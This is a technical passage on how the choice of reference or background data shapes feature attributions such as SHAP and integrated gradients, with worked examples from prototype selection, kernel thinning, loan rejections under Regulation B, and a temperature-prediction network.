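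Other methods ignore proportions. *ProtoSelect*, a documentation page from the software company Seldon, describes a method that Bien and Tibshirani proposed in 2012. Each prototype covers all points within a fixed radius. A good set of prototypes for a class is small and covers as many of that class's points as possible, but few points of other classes. A greedy algorithm scores each candidate by the number of new points it covers in its own class, minus the number of points it covers in other classes, minus a fixed penalty for adding a prototype. With a radius of 1, a penalty of 0.25 and all four example points in one class, a point at 0 scores 2.75 and the point at 10 scores 0.75. A second point at 0 would score −0.25, so the algorithm stops at {0, 10}. The result doesn't show that the prototype at 0 represents three times as many points as the one at 10.

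### Kernel thinning and the error bound

An explanation can use two kinds of samples. Background data serve as the references, and foreground data are the instances whose predictions the analyst explains, often to average the results into a picture of the whole model. A Shapley value for one loan applicant needs only background data, while SAGE, a global method that scores each feature by how much it improves the model's predictions overall, needs both.

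The error of a random background sample shrinks only with the square root of the sample's size, so it takes about 100 references for a 10% error and 10,000 for a 1% error. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that attributions and rankings become more stable as the background grows, and recommends using as much data as is practical, even the whole training set. But computing time is proportional to the number of references. In one experiment by Baniecki and colleagues, computing Shapley values for about 9,000 people took 30 minutes with 128 references and about 60 times as long with the full data.

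Compress then explain keeps the sample small but chooses it with kernel thinning, an algorithm that Dwivedi and Mackey introduced in *Kernel Thinning* (2021). The algorithm repeatedly splits the data in half. It goes through the points in pairs and sends one member of each pair to each half, using random choices biased towards keeping the halves similar under the kernel. Five rounds turn 1,024 points into 32 candidate samples of 32 points each. The algorithm then takes the best candidate and swaps its points for others from the dataset wherever that lowers the MMD, as the pseudocode in *Debiased Distribution Compression* (2024) shows.

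For data within a bounded region, kernel thinning reduces $n$ points to $\sqrt{n}$ with a worst-case error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. A random sample of the same size has an error of about $1/n^{1/4}$. For 10,000 points, the error is roughly 0.01 with kernel thinning and 0.1 with random sampling, if we ignore constants and the logarithm. The original algorithm takes time proportional to $n^2$, so Baniecki and colleagues used a faster version called Compress++, which chose 128 rows out of 20,000 in less than a second.

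They also prove a link between MMD and attribution error. Let $v_X(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ come from the explained instance and the rest come from rows of the dataset $X$, and let $v_Z(S)$ be the same average with rows from the sample $Z$. Then

$$|v_X(S) - v_Z(S)| \le C \cdot \mathrm{MMD}(X, Z)$$

where $C$ is the largest absolute value the model can output. The proof writes the gap as an integral of the model's output multiplied by the difference between two densities, then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A Shapley value averages differences between two such quantities, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, so its error is at most $2C \cdot \mathrm{MMD}$.

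The bound uses a version of MMD based on smoothed densities, and the last step of the proof holds only if the feature space has a volume of at most one, as it does when every feature ranges from 0 to 1. The bound also covers only the worst case. A low MMD keeps the error low, but a sample with a higher MMD can still give better attributions by chance, so only experiments can show the practical benefit.

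### Tests on more than 50 datasets

Baniecki and colleagues tested four explanation methods: SHAP, SAGE, expected gradients (integrated gradients averaged over many references) and feature effects, which plot how the output changes with one or two features. The models were neural networks and boosted decision trees, trained on more than 50 datasets. Each sample contained about $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ rows, and they repeated every sampling experiment 33 times. They measured error as the mean absolute difference between the explanation computed on the sample and the one computed on the full validation data. For large datasets, they used a subset 20 times the size of the sample instead of the full data.

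The table gives the errors for five datasets with neural networks. The figures are rescaled, so they are comparable only within a row and method.

| Dataset | SHAP, random → compressed | Reduction | SAGE, random → compressed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 73 → 58 | 21% | 63 → 38 | 40% |
| Reoffending | 11 → 6 | 45% | 28 → 17 | 39% |
| Synthetic | 15 → 11 | 27% | 52 → 29 | 44% |
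| Loan default | 25 → 17 | 32% | 28 → 16 | 43% |
| Home-equity credit | 72 → 48 | 33% | 29 → 21 | 28% |

Compression also made the results about twice as stable from one repetition to the next. On all five datasets, it was better than random sampling at identifying the most important features (the top three for reoffending, the top five for census income). Rankings from a random sample therefore depend partly on which examples happen to be drawn, and someone could abuse this by drawing new samples until a sensitive feature dropped down the list.

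In one illustrative run on the reoffending data, where the model outputs a probability, the average SHAP error was 0.0227 with random references and 0.0032 with compressed ones. This 86% reduction is larger than the 45% average for that dataset. The error with random references averaged about two percentage points per feature, but it can be much larger for individual people.

Compression had a similar advantage for image classifiers, lowering the error of expected gradients by 35% on handwritten digits, 40% on pictures of clothing and 21% on small colour photographs. Across the experiments, random sampling often needed two to three times as many references to reach the same error. The improvement was smaller, on average, when SAGE also used the compressed sample as foreground data. The foreground sample may matter less in some settings. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) compared global SHAP rankings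 from 50, 100 and 300 explained instances with rankings from up to 600, and found them already stable at the smaller sizes.

Clustering is a common alternative to random sampling, but it often did worse than compression. Baniecki and colleagues used k-medoids, which chooses data points to minimize the total distance from every point to the nearest chosen one. They found that it did not consistently bring the sample's distribution closer to that of the data. The four-point example suggests why. The pair {0, 10} has a total distance of zero, the best possible, but weighting the two references equally counts the point at 10 twice as heavily as it should.

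SHAP's software has a clustering option that weights each cluster's centre, which corrects the proportions, but the centres still leave out the variation within each cluster. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that cluster centres therefore define Shapley values for a different, simplified population, rather than approximating the values for the full data as random and compressed samples do.

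Kernel thinning compares rows by distance, which has no obvious meaning for categories such as occupation. On the larger collection of datasets, Baniecki and colleagues replaced each category with a number based on the outcomes of the cases in it. They also used one standard kernel width throughout, and other widths might have given better or worse results.

### Whether prototypes help people

People may learn little from a sample even if it produces accurate attributions. *Tree Space Prototypes* (Tan, Soloviev and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people understand a model better from prototypes or from Shapley values. The models combine many decision trees, each of which sorts an instance into a leaf through a series of yes-or-no questions. For a random forest, the distance between two instances is the share of trees that sort them into different leaves, so instances are close if the model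 treats them alike, even if their features differ. The most representative handwritten digits under this distance included a hooked 9 and a closed 4, which ordinary pixel distance missed.

In the user study, people recruited online predicted whether a model would classify a car as fuel efficient. Each person judged 13 cars using either prototypes or Shapley plots. Of the 42 people who passed the attention checks, those with prototypes predicted the model's output correctly 79% of the time and those with Shapley plots 72%, a difference of less than one car per person. The p-value was 0.035 in a one-sided test for an advantage of prototypes, and would be about 0.07 in a two-sided test. The two groups were about equally confident. No group worked without explanations, so the study did not measure how much either kind helped.

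*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) included a comparison group. Twenty-five people saw prototypes from a simulated racing car's decisions, and another 25 read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. The prototypes helped people anticipate the car's failures but did not make them more confident overall. Since the comparison group saw no images, any set of example images might have helped as well.

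Prototypes are also harder to interpret when each case has dozens of features, because the reader has to work out which similarities matter. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025), in *This part looks alike this*, address this by marking "alike parts", the features that matter for both the explained instance and its nearest prototype. They compute feature attributions for both, square them, and scale each set to sum to one. They then multiply the two values for each feature and mark the features whose product is above average.

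Their worked example concerns the quality of an apple:

| | Size | Sweetness | Ripeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution for the apple | −2.77 | −1.72 | 3.65 |
| Attribution for the prototype | −0.97 | −3.07 | 3.16 |
| Product according to the formula | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.234 |

The four other features have products close to zero, and the average over all seven is 0.042, so the formula marks ripeness and sweetness. The published example also marks size, using weights that do not follow from the printed attributions. Because of the squaring, a feature that raises the apple's score but lowers the prototype's can still count as shared.

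The marked features depend on which prototype is used for comparison. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, the nearest prototype under the original selection method shared only glucose as an important feature. When Karolczak and Stefanowski added feature attributions to the selection criterion, the nearest prototype was a different patient, who shared glucose, age and family history.

The paper's abstract reports better user comprehension, but its experiments involved no users, and the follow-up *Alike Parts* (2026) calls this benefit a hypothesis that still needs testing. Karolczak and Stefanowski argue for wider use of prototypes in *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), but concede that the cognitive benefits of prototypes remain largely unproven in real, high-stress settings. They also warn that too many prototypes overload readers and that showing real patients' or customers' records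 can breach their privacy.

### Matching frequencies or covering behaviours

A sample can be representative because it matches the frequencies in the data, as measured by MMD, or because it covers every kind of behaviour, however rare. A small sample usually cannot do both. Suppose a model classifies 10,000 X-rays and relies on a hospital tag in 20 of them, and an analyst has time to look at 100. Those 20 cases make up only 0.2% of the data, so the sample of 100 that best matches the frequencies would include none of them.

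| Sample of 100 | Share of tagged X-rays | Squared MMD | Shows the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tagged X-ray | 0% | 0.000008 | No |
| One tagged X-ray | 1% | 0.000128 | Yes |

The discrepancies assume a kernel that distinguishes only between tagged and untagged X-rays. Including one tagged X-ray makes the squared MMD sixteen times as large as including none, so a method that minimizes it will select no tagged X-rays. A random sample would miss all 20 tagged X-rays about 82% of the time. Without weights, the analyst would need 500 X-rays to match the frequencies exactly and still see the fault.

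Weights solve the problem in principle, since a single tagged X-ray with a weight of 0.002 has exactly the right influence. But a method like ProtoDash is unlikely to select it, because leaving it out adds only 0.000004 to the squared MMD. Selecting X-rays that capture the ordinary variety among the other 9,980 will usually reduce the squared MMD more.

Rare words also distorted the results when Baniecki and colleagues averaged LIME explanations of a language model that classifies film reviews, so they used samples eight times larger than usual. Even so, in their example, the random sample had no review containing the important word "superbly", and the compressed sample had none containing "disgrace".

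Using a sample chosen for coverage as the reference causes the opposite error. If the tag alone raises the model's output from 0 to 1, the tag's attribution for a tagged X-ray is 0.998 against the full dataset, but only 0.5 against a pair of one tagged and one untagged X-ray. The analyst therefore needs one sample that matches the data to compute the attributions, and another that covers the rare cases to choose which attributions to read.

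## A rejected loan compared with all applicants or with accepted ones

People who are refused a loan usually want to know what set them apart from the people who got one. Comparing them with references that represent all applicants does not quite show this, because those applicants include others the lender refused. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) argue that analysts should choose references to fit the question, and they try this approach on models of loans, incomes and bicycle rentals.

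Attributions for the same prediction can differ because of sampling error, which arises when a few references represent a large group and shrinks as the analyst adds more. They can also differ because the analyst compared the prediction with a different group, which changes the question. Adding references does not remove a difference caused by changing the group.

### Averaging over single references

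A single-reference game is the Shapley calculation for one reference $r$. The payoff of a set of features $S$ is the output for the hybrid input minus the output at the reference:

$$v_{x,r}(S) = f(x_S;\, r_{N \setminus S}) - f(r)$$

A reference distribution $D$ gives each possible reference a probability, such as its share among past applicants. Merrick and Taly prove that the Shapley values against $D$ are the average of the Shapley values against each reference:

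$$\phi_i(v_{x,D}) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\bigl[\phi_i(v_{x,r})\bigr]$$

The proof starts from the definition of the payoff against $D$, which for every set $S$ is the average of the single-reference payoffs. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of payoffs, and the weights do not depend on the reference, so averaging the payoffs gives the same result as averaging the attributions. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) contains a similar proof.

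Their toy example is a moving company whose model hires only men who lift well. The model has two yes-or-no features, and the explained instance is a man who lifts well, (1, 1). When he is compared with a woman who lifts badly, (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1 only after both features have switched. The feature that switches second gets all the credit, so each gets half when averaged over the two possible orders. When he is compared with a man who lifts badly, only lifting differs, so it gets all the credit.

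| Reference (male, good lifter) | Attribution to sex | Attribution to lifting | Share of applicants | Share if uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Weighting the references by the actual applicants gives sex 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and lifting 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45. A uniform distribution, which weights all four references equally, gives each feature 0.375. Both results are exact, so the whole difference comes from the change of question.

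Merrick and Taly find the unequal result counterintuitive because the model treats the two features alike. But the result makes sense as an answer to why this man scored higher than the other applicants. Nine in ten of them were men, so his sex rarely set him apart. The same result would mislead someone checking for discrimination. Comparing him with a woman who lifts well would isolate the effect of sex and attribute the whole difference in score to it, but no such woman applied, so that comparison has no weight in the average.

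The original definition of SHAP does not fit this scheme because it fills in missing features with values from people who share the features already known, so the references change with the set $S$. Suppose the company's model hires every man and ignores lifting. All the good lifters in the data are men, so learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1, and lifting and sex each get 0.05. With the applicants as a fixed reference distribution, sex gets 0.10 and lifting gets 0. Merrick and Taly prove that a feature the model ignores gets zero under any fixed reference distribution.

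Suppose a woman who lifts well now applies and the toy model rejects her. Every applicant it accepted is a man who lifts well, so compared with them, sex gets −1 and lifting gets 0. Compared with all the earlier applicants, sex gets −0.7 and lifting gets +0.2. The 0.2 comes entirely from comparisons with men who lift badly, whom the model also rejected. She lifts better than those men, but that doesn't explain how she differs from the accepted applicants.

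### The Lending Club applicant

Merrick and Taly trained a model on data from the online lender Lending Club to predict whether a borrower would default. The model combines many decision trees and uses five features. It gave one applicant a risk score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. They explained this score by comparing the applicant first with all applicants and then with only those the model would accept.

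| References | Average score | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The 95% confidence intervals are no wider than ±0.0007, so sampling error cannot account for the differences. Accepted applicants have lower scores than applicants overall, so comparing the rejected loan with them leaves a gap of 0.23 to explain instead of 0.14. The three features that had seemed irrelevant account for 0.07 of the additional 0.09.

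Those features disappeared because of the averaging. The paper gives the share of accepted applications as 15% in the text and 20% in a table. Even at 20%, an attribution of 0.02 against accepted applicants adds only 0.004 to the average over all applicants, which rounds to zero. Averaging can also hide effects that cancel. When Merrick and Taly divided the references into groups, the debt ratio raised the applicant's risk by 0.04 compared with one group (a quarter of all applicants) and lowered it by 0.05 or 0.06 compared with two others (together 29%).

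Recently opened accounts rank first and address second in both rows, so a lender that listed only two reasons would give the same two either way. Under a uniform distribution over all possible feature values, however, address leads with 0.07, and recently opened accounts drop to 0.03, behind credit score. The paper does not explain why income has a positive attribution, which is odd for an applicant it describes as a high-income borrower.

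*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) also argues that the contrastive question should determine the choice of references. In its example, a rejected applicant receives an explanation that uses the whole training set as the reference. The applicant learns that one feature lowered their risk of rejection compared with typical values of that feature, but not which features mattered most for the rejection or what to change.

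### When the main reason changes

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements this duty, gives two example methods. Both identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average, taken either over applicants at or slightly above the passing score or over all applicants. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) also describes comparisons with people who received credit or with the general population. These methods do not require Shapley values, but the lender faces much the same choice of reference as in the Lending Club case.

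The choice of comparison group can change the leading reason given for declining an applicant. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and a model that declines the riskiest 20% of applicants. They compared each declined applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or as the most similar to the applicant. They measured similarity by how often the model's decision trees sorted two people into the same leaf. The leading reason differed between the two methods for 32% of declined applicants.

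One declined applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the credit available on revolving accounts such as credit cards. The attributions are in log-odds, a scale for probabilities, and the total gap to explain was about 1.76 in both versions.

| References | Share with an overdue account | Average use of credit limit | Attribution to overdue accounts | Attribution to revolving credit |
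|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random people who just passed | 54% | 53% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| Similar people who just passed | 100% | 27% | 0.61 | 1.14 |

The random group used as much of its credit as the applicant did, so revolving credit explained almost nothing. Everyone in the similar group had been overdue too, which left heavy borrowing as the main difference. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large.

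Some of the 32% may be sampling error, since each applicant had only 50 random references. But the similar and random references also differed systematically. Among applicants whose leading reason moved from overdue accounts to revolving credit, the similar references averaged 1.02 overdue accounts and the random ones 0.61. The model's errors mattered much less. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same references, changed the leading reason for about 7% of applicants.

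A lender can avoid sampling error by using a single reference. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) builds one inside the acceptance region from the 75th percentile of each feature. For one declined applicant, the age of the credit record accounted for about 60% of the gap and recent credit inquiries for about 31%. But a person at the 75th percentile on every feature may not exist, and choosing a different percentile would change the comparison.

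Choosing suitable references does not prevent unrealistic hybrids either. *RelShap* (2026) points out that the default version of SHAP breaks the dependencies between features taken from the explained instance and features taken from a reference. A hybrid might have one person's balance, another's credit limit and a utilization rate that fits neither. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore switch balance, limit and utilization together.

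### Confidence intervals and the spread behind an average

Because an attribution against a group is an average, ordinary statistics can show how precise it is. For $N$ randomly drawn references whose attributions have mean $\bar\phi_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar\phi_i \pm \frac{1.96\, s_i}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This takes no further Shapley computations. Merrick and Taly also show that the formula works when the software samples the orders in which features switch, as long as the sampling is unbiased and independent of the references.

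They tried it on a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, explaining its forecast of 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May. With 100 random references, the attribution for the hour of the day was −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, so even its sign was unknown. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. This interval was a tenth as wide because the test set, which covers 2012, has nearly a hundred times as many hours as the random sample.

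The hour had the largest attribution of all five features in over 60% of the individual comparisons. It added 140 rentals to the forecast when compared with a group of quiet hours that averaged 28, and subtracted 247 when compared with busy hours that averaged 375. These effects almost cancel in the average, so the precise answer of about 3 rentals makes the hour look unimportant.

The first interval implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals. Adding references narrows the interval around the average, but the standard deviation stays about the same because it describes real differences between the comparisons. An analyst who reports only the average and its interval leaves out most of the information from the comparisons. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread before relying on an average.

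Sampling error is common in practice. SHAP's official software warned users who supplied more than 100 references, but *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that 100 can be too few. On one large credit dataset, two runs with different sets of 100 random references disagreed about the three most important features in 49% of comparisons, compared with 19% when each run used 1,600. The most important feature differed in 43% of comparisons with 100 random references and in 32% with 100 compressed ones. On a small diabetes dataset, using all 313 training cases as references nearly eliminated the disagreement.

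Explanations can differ between runs even when the model's prediction is confident. In the same study, a model gave one loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. In one run, the main reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while in another they were savings, checking account and credit history. The software had sampled combinations of features as well as references, so the references may not account for all of the difference.

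A confidence interval covers only the error from drawing references at random. A biased background sample can mislead however narrow the interval looks.

### Separating the answers inside an average

The third model predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. Merrick and Taly chose a highly educated person whom the model scored at only about 0.06. They computed attributions against references from the data, then used k-means clustering to group references that produced similar attributions.

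| References | Share of references | Average score | Capital gain | Education | Marital status | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | – | 0.82 | −0.79 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Everyone in the data | 100% | 0.24 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Cluster 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Cluster 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cluster 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
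| Cluster 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Cluster 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | 0.01 | −0.47 | −0.14 | −0.04 |

With the uniform distribution, the explanation attributes almost the whole low score to capital gain. This person had no capital gain, but neither did over 90% of the people in the data. A uniform draw from the range of possible capital gains is almost never exactly zero, so the explanation compares the person with a population in which practically everyone has made money on investments.

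The comparison is informative once the references are split into clusters. Cluster 3 consists of the few real people with high capital gains. Their scores are close to 1, and capital gain is what separates them from the explained person. Averaging over all references shrinks this effect to −0.03. More than half the references are in cluster 2, where scores are about as low as this person's and attributions are near zero, which pulls the overall average toward zero. Education also nearly vanishes in that average, although it raises the person's score compared with cluster 4 and lowers it sharply compared with cluster 5.

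An analyst still has to decide which clusters matter. Merrick and Taly say they chose five clusters arbitrarily. Because the clustering uses the attributions, the analyst also has to look up who is in a cluster to understand what comparison its row shows. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) avoids that step by first clustering the training data on a few chosen features, then using one cluster as the reference distribution.

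### Whether choosing the references makes attributions arbitrary

Analysts who can choose the references can choose them to get the explanation they want. For example, the moving company could compare the man it hired only with other men. Sex would then receive an attribution of exactly zero, which would make a model that never hires women appear to ignore sex.

Sundararajan and Najmi recommend something similar for a good purpose. They suggest comparing a refused loan applicant with a reference that matches them on everything they cannot change, so that the attributions cover only what they can change. This helps the applicant decide what to do next, but it would hide age discrimination from an auditor, because the applicant and the reference would be the same age.

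Merrick and Taly reply that existing methods already choose references. KernelSHAP, the most widely used version of SHAP, draws them from the data. QII draws each feature separately from its own distribution, which in the hiring example attributes 0.075 to sex and 0.475 to lifting. IME, an older method, uses the uniform distribution. Even a user who accepts the default is therefore making a particular comparison. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data rarely offers a neutral reference.

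Even the average output is an odd foil because, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes, there may be no possible case with that output. Drawing references one at a time gives each comparison a definite output as its foil, but the same paper points out that someone then has to specify the distribution they are drawn from and estimate the result from a sample.

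The reply shows that analysts have to choose a comparison group, but that does not mean every choice is equally good. A fixed rule, such as always using all applicants, would stop lenders from choosing whichever group gives a convenient answer. However, in the Lending Club case, that rule would have hidden three features that separated the rejected applicant from the accepted ones.

An analyst who chooses references selectively can hide a feature the model uses, as the moving company could, but can't make a feature the model doesn't use appear to matter, because that feature gets zero attribution against any fixed distribution. Completeness also limits the analyst by fixing the sum of the attributions. An auditor who suspects concealment can repeat the calculation with other references.

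Some recent criticism of SHAP is about the comparison it makes by default. In an experiment in *VARSHAP* (2025), changing the model's rule for one group of patients altered the attributions of a patient far from that group, and one feature's attribution went from positive to negative. The attributions should change in this case, because the distant group was among the references and the model now treated its members differently. *VARSHAP* counts the change as a flaw because the attributions no longer reflect what drives the prediction locally, but anyone interested only in similar patients can leave the distant group out of the references. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) similarly chooses references that resemble the unusual reading it explains.

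The best protection against picking a convenient reference is to write down the contrastive question before computing anything. If grading software gives an essay a B+, Merrick and Taly suggest comparing it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, instead of with all essays. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which deals with models of physical systems, joins other work in recommending that the reference be reported with the attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi concede that sometimes no reference is clearly better than another. A lender in that position could explain a rejection by comparing the applicant both with all applicants and with those who were narrowly accepted, and say where the two explanations differ.

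## One temperature map explained against four baselines

A lender can use the people who got loans as a comparison group. A model that predicts a temperature doesn't sort its outputs into accepted and rejected, so the analyst has to choose another temperature to compare the prediction with. Mamalakis and colleagues explained one network's prediction for one map against four references, called baselines, and the regions that looked important changed with the baseline.

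### The network and its task

Global temperature changes partly because greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and solar radiation force it up or down, and partly because the climate fluctuates on its own. The best-known fluctuation is the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, an irregular warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific. Forced changes are hard to separate from fluctuations in the real world, which has only one history. A climate model can simulate the same period many times under the same forcing. The fluctuations differ between simulations, so averaging the simulations largely cancels them and leaves the forced change.

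The study used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100, which follow historical conditions until 2014 and the SSP3-7.0 scenario afterwards. Each map shows one year's mean air temperature at 10,512 points on the globe. The network receives a map from a single simulation and predicts that year's global mean temperature averaged over all 80, so it has to ignore fluctuations specific to that simulation. The network is small, with two hidden layers of eight and five units. Mamalakis and colleagues trained it on 70 simulations and tested it on the other 10, where its mean error was 0.068°C.

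The explained instance is the map for 2022 in the 80th simulation. The network predicted 15.4°C, almost exactly the true value.

### Four references and four questions

Mamalakis and colleagues computed the attributions with integrated gradients and with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks. Both methods satisfy completeness, so each set of attributions sums to the difference, in degrees, between the network's outputs for the explained map and the baseline. All the baselines except the all-zero map come from the same simulation as the explained map.

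| Reference | Output | Difference to explain | Question | Regions that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero map | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Why 15.4°C rather than 0°C? | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | What made 2022 warmer than the late 1800s? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| Year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | What made 2022 cooler than 2025? | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
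| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | What made 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

Mamalakis and colleagues take the first result to mean that the network has learned that the globe cannot be at 0°C because the tropics and subtropics store so much heat. The result may instead reflect the choice of reference, since attributions grow with the distance between the input and the reference, and the tropics are far from 0°C. Sarpong and Commey warn that a zero reference conflates "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". The network's training data also included no map of zeros, so its output for one is an extrapolation.

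The comparisons with the past and with the end of the century highlight nearly the same regions, with opposite signs. The high latitudes contribute very little to either, although they warm a great deal. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that temperatures there fluctuate too much from year to year to be a reliable sign of forced warming.

The simulated year 2025 has a strong El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, which neither method highlights. A large difference that gets almost no attribution is good evidence that the network barely responds to it, as the task requires. Comparing with a single year tests this better than comparing with the two 31-year averages, which smooth out such fluctuations. However, the 0.3°C to explain is only about four times the network's mean error, so the finer details of this map are less reliable than those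 of the others.

### Why the tropics and the Himalayas change places

Much of the deep tropics stands out against the zero map but not against any of the other three baselines. The Himalayas are among the most important regions in the comparison with 1850–1880, but not in the comparison with zero.

A made-up linear model with two regions shows how this can happen. It multiplies a tropical ocean's temperature by 0.1 and a mountain range's temperature by 0.5, then adds the results. In the year being explained, the ocean is at 27°C and the mountains are at 1°C, so the output is 2.7 + 0.5 = 3.2.

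| Reference | Ocean | Mountains | Output | Attribution to ocean | Attribution to mountains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0°C | 0°C | 0 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Past climate | 26°C | −1°C | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Another map with the same output | 16°C | 1°C | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

The model responds five times as strongly to the mountains as to the ocean, but the mountains are close to 0°C, so they receive little attribution when the baseline is zero. Something similar probably happened to the Himalayas, where yearly temperatures are low, and to parts of the Southern Ocean.

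The last row shows that the reference's output alone does not determine the attributions. Its reference has the same output as the past climate, so the difference to explain is the same, but that difference is now attributed entirely to the ocean. In the climate study, many maps would make the network predict 14.1°C. The attributions describe the warming since 1850–1880 only because the reference is a map of that period.

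Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) start from the output instead in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*. They want users to name a reference value as part of the question, and they illustrate why with an auction. Two people bid 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. If the reference price is zero, Shapley values split the credit roughly in half (650 and 450), because either bid alone would have raised a good price. But if the seller would not accept less than 1,000, the question becomes why the item sold for 100 more than that, and only the first bidder contributed to the difference.

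Letzgus and colleagues recognise that many inputs can produce the chosen value and that picking one of them may bias the explanation. Averaging over several inputs reduces this bias but does not remove it, and takes more computing time.

### Hidden zero references

For each of the four references, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP produced almost identical maps. Agreement like this is guaranteed when a model is additive, which means that its output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$. Changing one feature then moves the output by the same amount whatever the other features are. The order in which features switch makes no difference, nor does the path from the reference to the explained instance, so both methods give

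$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - g_i(r_i)$$

Mamalakis and colleagues think the two methods agree because the network's task is close to averaging temperatures over the globe, which is additive. A deeper network with 12 hidden layers gave very similar results. When a model's features interact, the two methods can disagree even with the same reference, as they did for the model that returns the smaller of two numbers.

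Other methods have a reference built in. Input×gradient multiplies each feature by the gradient at the explained instance, which amounts to a comparison with an all-zero input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward through the network, layer by layer, dividing the output among the units that contributed to it. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that the basic version of LRP reduces to input×gradient in networks made of piecewise linear units, so there it also uses the all-zero input as its reference.

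This makes it easy to compare methods unfairly. Suppose an analyst explains the two-region model with input×gradient, then with integrated gradients against the past climate. The first method ranks the ocean above the mountains by 2.7 to 0.5, and the second ranks the mountains above the ocean by 1.0 to 0.1. The methods would agree exactly if they used the same reference, but an analyst who doesn't realize this might conclude that they contradict each other or that one is faulty. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that studies in their field usually do not discuss the reference, so readers cannot tell when methods have been compared using different ones.

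An implicit baseline of zero can also hide the features that decide a prediction. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, trained a network to judge whether circular or square frames cover more of an image. Pixels in a frame were 1 and all others were 0. The network was right more than 99% of the time, and input×gradient highlighted the frames, as it should.

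They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer to keep every prediction the same. The frames now had the value 0 and the background −1. Input×gradient, most versions of LRP, and integrated gradients with a zero reference now gave the body of each frame no attribution, and most of them highlighted only the outlines. Deep SHAP's results stayed similar because it takes its reference from the data. Integrated gradients can also avoid the problem if the user shifts the reference along with the data.

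Climate researchers routinely make such shifts when they change units. A temperature of zero means the freezing point of water in Celsius and absolute zero in kelvin. If the data are deviations from the long-term average, zero means the year matched that average.

### Whether one reference is enough for a classifier

Mamalakis and colleagues see less need for several references in classification. They argue that the classes already supply the "as opposed to" part of the question, so a single neutral reference that contains no information and makes every class equally likely should be enough. They credit the idea to Sundararajan and colleagues, who recommend a reference with no signal and a near-zero score, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. The two descriptions agree when there are a thousand classes, because equally likely classes would each score 0.001, but with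 only two classes each would score 0.5, which is not near zero.

The argument is incomplete because classes determine which output to compare with, but not which input. The Lending Club model was used for a yes-or-no decision, yet comparing the rejected applicant with accepted applicants instead of all applicants revealed three more reasons.

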